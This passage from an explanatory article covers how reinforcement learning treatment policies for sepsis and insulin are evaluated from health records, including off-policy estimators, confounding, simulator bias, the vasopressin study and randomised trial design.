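An estimate can be biased even when its effective sample size is large. In the cohort, the false estimate of 10.2% has an effective sample size of 450, compared with 178 for the correct estimate of 32%. Recording severity makes the weights less equal, because the few severe patients who were untreated have to represent all 500 severe patients.

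Errors in β also compound with each decision. If a model of the clinicians underestimates the probability of each recorded action by a tenth, a patient's importance weight is 11% too high after one decision and 187% too high after ten. The model can therefore predict the next order well and still be too inaccurate for evaluating a long course of treatment.

A policy that stays close to clinicians' decisions loses less data. Where PROP-RL leaves the decision to the clinician, the ratio π/β is 1, so the decision doesn't change the patient's weight. This partly explains why its effective sample size was in the thousands, while those of some of the sepsis policies were below ten. For the same reason, researchers can evaluate small changes to practice much more reliably than large ones.

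### Estimates from a patient model

Another approach is to predict the policy's results instead of looking for patients who match it. Fitted Q-evaluation does this by training a model to satisfy

Q^π(h_t, a_t) = E[ r_t + γ Σ_{a'} π(a' | h_{t+1}) Q^π(h_{t+1}, a') ]

This is the Bellman equation with the policy's choice of next treatment in place of the best one. The model can learn from every recorded step, including those of patients whose treatment later departed from the policy, so the estimate varies less by chance. But where clinicians rarely gave the treatment the policy recommends, the estimate depends on the model's extrapolation.

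Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. They start with the model's prediction and correct it using the recorded outcomes, as in the formula for choosing the best clinician. Suppose the cohort's records include severity, but a poor model predicts that 20% of all patients would die without the drug. Among the 50 untreated severe patients, it expects 10 deaths when there were 30. Among the 400 untreated mild ones, it expects 80 when there were 16. The corrected estimate is

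0.20 + [10 × (30 − 10) + 1.25 × (16 − 80)] / 1,000 = 0.32

The weights have corrected the model's error. A correct model can also make up for wrong weights. If it predicts 60% and 4% for the two groups, its errors average zero in each group, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. But if the records omit severity, the model and the weights are both wrong in the same way, and the estimate is again 10.2%.

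Over a long course of treatment, the corrections use the same extreme weights as importance sampling. Lee, Tang and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, a patient model and a doubly robust estimator alongside their main method. When several estimators agree, an error specific to one is less likely. Their agreement is weaker evidence against confounding, which can bias all of them.

### Scoring a policy with the data that misled it

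Developers should not score a policy in the simulator that trained it. In the earlier example of fluid doses, a policy learned to give six litres because its simulator predicted 94% survival, when the true rate would be 64%. If developers tested the policy in the same simulator, they would get 94% again, even if they started from new patients' records. Training a second simulator on other patients would expose chance errors, but the second simulator might extend the trend in the same wrong way.

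Frost and colleagues found a similar failure when they divided records into regular time steps. They used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect controller generated the training data by setting insulin doses at irregular intervals of up to two hours. The researchers trained policies on these data, either with the original timing or averaged over longer steps, then tested them on simulated patients not used in training.

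Fitted Q-evaluation predicted the results of the reinforcement learning policies fairly well with the original timing. With steps of two or four hours, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the controller that had produced its data. Evaluation on the averaged records did not reveal this, because those records contained the same distortions that had skewed the policies' training.

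The distortion also occurs in real records. Nurses and doctors treating MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions typically raised the dose within 15 minutes of a high glucose reading, so the reading and the response usually fell within one time step. To avoid using information from the future, researchers usually pair each dose with the previous step's measurements. The high glucose then appears to follow the dose increase it prompted. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of the reading-response pairs they examined.

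Reading individual cases can reveal errors that do not show up in an average. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician using 20,090 intensive care admissions and looked for recommendations that differed sharply from what clinicians did. In one state with mostly normal measurements, clinicians usually gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, although clinicians had chosen that combination in only 6 of 632 cases.

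One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and the recommended fluid could have harmed her lungs. In two of five simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, though doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug first. Another patient survived in all five simulated futures but in reality died of respiratory failure. This patient had lung cancer, which doctors diagnosed during the stay.

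### Choosing a fair comparison

Testing a policy in a simulator also requires a stand-in for the clinicians, and developers may use a behaviour-cloned model. If the clone has less information than the clinicians had, the comparison is unfair. In the cohort whose records omit severity, 25% of patients die under a policy of treating everyone, compared with 28.15% under a clone that samples its actions, so the policy appears to save about three lives per 100 patients. But only 23.6% die under the real clinicians, because they can see who is severely ill. Replacing them with the policy would cause more than one extra death per 100 patients.

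The clinicians' recorded outcomes are a better standard, since they include the benefit of everything the clinicians knew. They also require no model, provided that the comparison uses the same patients. A clone is still useful as a separate baseline for checking whether a more complicated method improves on imitation. With severity recorded, a clone that always takes the more likely action achieves 22%, which is the best possible result. A reinforcement learning policy that also achieved 22% would beat the clinicians but only match the clone.

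Luo's Oxford thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), recommends comparing reinforcement learning with supervised models and simple rules, using several estimators and separate groups of patients. Luo's policies for insulin in intensive care performed about as well as clinicians in such an evaluation. In the rheumatoid arthritis study discussed earlier, simply giving the most common treatment scored higher than deep Q-learning, which shows why such baselines matter.

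A simple rule used to test a learned policy must be a strong one. A policy that starts a drug early will easily beat a rule that waits until patients are extremely ill, but the comparison won't show whether doctors need the policy or could simply start the drug earlier.

### Moving a policy to another setting

Testing a policy at other hospitals can show whether it was shaped by local habits or by chance patterns that looked like treatment effects, but it does not remove confounding. If ten hospitals treated patients as in the invented cohort and none recorded severity, all ten would produce the same false estimate of 10.2% for withholding the drug, and their agreement would make it more convincing.

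A policy may also lack the information it needs in a new setting. The AI Clinician's developers built it for intensive care, but many important decisions about sepsis come earlier, in the emergency department. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the data available there are adequate for the model. The model uses dozens of measurements summarised over four hours, while a patient who has just arrived may have a blood pressure reading but no laboratory results.

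### The vasopressin study

The largest recent test of a learned sepsis policy across hospitals concerns when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Guidelines leave the timing open. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, using the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

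| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

A learned policy for when to start vasopressin had a higher estimated reward than the clinicians under importance sampling. In a concordance analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). But among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

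Hospitals that start vasopressin early may also watch patients more closely or treat the infection sooner, which could explain this result. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention closer monitoring as a possible explanation, and their data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Confounding by severity does not obviously explain the result, because it would normally make an extra drug look harmful.

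They measured the study's sensitivity to such factors with an E-value, which is the strength of hidden confounding that could explain away a result. For a risk ratio below 1, with R as its inverse,

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

When deaths are common, researchers often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is 0.90. R is then 1.11, and E is 1.46, the published value. A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it were linked to both matching care and survival by a factor of 1.46. Similarly, links of 1.27 would bring the upper end of the interval to "no effect". Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

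Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, checking for associations where there should be no real effect, and found no significant association in either. In one, they tested whether care that matched the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. This test can catch some errors in the analysis but not confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours.

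The association with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the hourly discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) question the study's reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Before discounting, 20 such reductions would cancel out a death. They suggest testing a version in which the smaller rewards can never outweigh mortality.

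Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules in the comparison. One rule started vasopressin when lactate rose above 4, another when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7, and a third when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after shock began. All three did worse than the clinicians. Murray and colleagues consider these rules to start the drug too late to be clinically relevant, and propose starting it at a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or six hours after shock begins. The learned policy would have to beat these earlier rules to show that its hourly calculations improve on a simple rule.

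Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs offer little support for a large benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The policy's odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is closer to the trials' combined figure, and the trials did not test the policy's timing. Still, they give no firm evidence that the drug saves lives.

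The AI Clinician favoured more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, reports two large randomised trials of a related strategy, starting vasopressors before completing fluid treatment. The strategy did not improve survival when doctors used it for all patients. The review attributes the conflicting results of observational studies to confounding by severity and to differing definitions of "early". A policy that picks the right patients could still help, but these trials did not test one.

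In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said that the study of the vasopressin policy does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

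### Trials of insulin dosing

Policies for insulin dosing are easier to test than those for sepsis treatment because blood sugar responds within hours and doctors can measure it continuously. In 2023, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reported an early trial of a policy that had learned from a simulated patient model. Sixteen hospital patients received the policy's doses, and their average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. None had severely low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the regular meals and closer attention that often lower blood sugar in hospital.

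*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an AI system that chooses insulin doses. The trial assigned 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to the system's doses or to doses chosen by senior specialists with more than ten years' experience. Sensors recorded the patients' blood sugar for five days. The patients could not see the readings, and the physicians did not use them to make treatment decisions.

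| | AI system | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 74 |
| Time with blood sugar in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Patients with a severe low | 0 | 0 |

The adjusted difference in time within the target range was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favor, or about 39 minutes a day. The 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. Before the trial, Ying and colleagues had decided to call the system non-inferior if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. The trial did not show that the system was better than the specialists.

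The trial provides much stronger evidence than any off-policy estimate, because patients were randomly assigned to their type of care. Matching senior specialists would also be valuable in hospitals that have none. But physicians reviewed every dose and accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the system only under supervision. Its patients had no severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and it was too short to measure the long-term complications of diabetes. Because it tested the system as a whole, it also cannot show whether reinforcement learning would do better than a simpler way of calculating doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different kinds of program.

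### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether a policy beats usual care, researchers would first have to freeze it so that nobody could adjust it as results came in. They could then record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. This would reveal missing data and absurd doses, and clinicians could explain why they had chosen differently. But the new records would again describe only patients receiving usual care, so random assignment would still be necessary.

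A trial of a learned policy should concentrate on patients for whom the policy and clinicians disagree, since the others would receive the same treatment either way. For example, PROP-RL was estimated to reduce deaths among all patients from 6.22% to 5.70%, and a trial would need about 65,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For stays that included a state where the policy departed from the clinicians' majority choice, the estimated fall was from 3.8% to 2.2%, and about 3,600 patients would be enough.

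Clinicians must be able to override a recommendation, but the analysis should keep each patient in her assigned group. Leaving out patients whose doctors refused the recommendation would bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed. Overrides also make the effect harder to detect. If they halved the benefit in the smaller PROP-RL group, the trial would need about 16,000 patients instead of 3,600.

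Clinicians in the comparison group should not see the policy's suggestions. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the policy to all their patients. Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals, but the trial would then need more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to be similar. A third group should follow the best simple rule, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 µg/kg/min. The main outcome should matter to patients, such as survival at 90 days, and researchers should count harms separately.

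Such a trial would give the right answer in the invented cohort even if nobody recorded severity. Suppose researchers assigned 500 patients to receive the drug, 500 to go without it, and 500 to the clinicians' judgement. They would expect 125 deaths in the first group, 160 in the second and 118 in the third. The policy of withholding the drug, which had looked good in the records, would do worst. To show reliably that the clinicians do better than treating everyone, researchers would need about 15,000 patients in each of those two groups.
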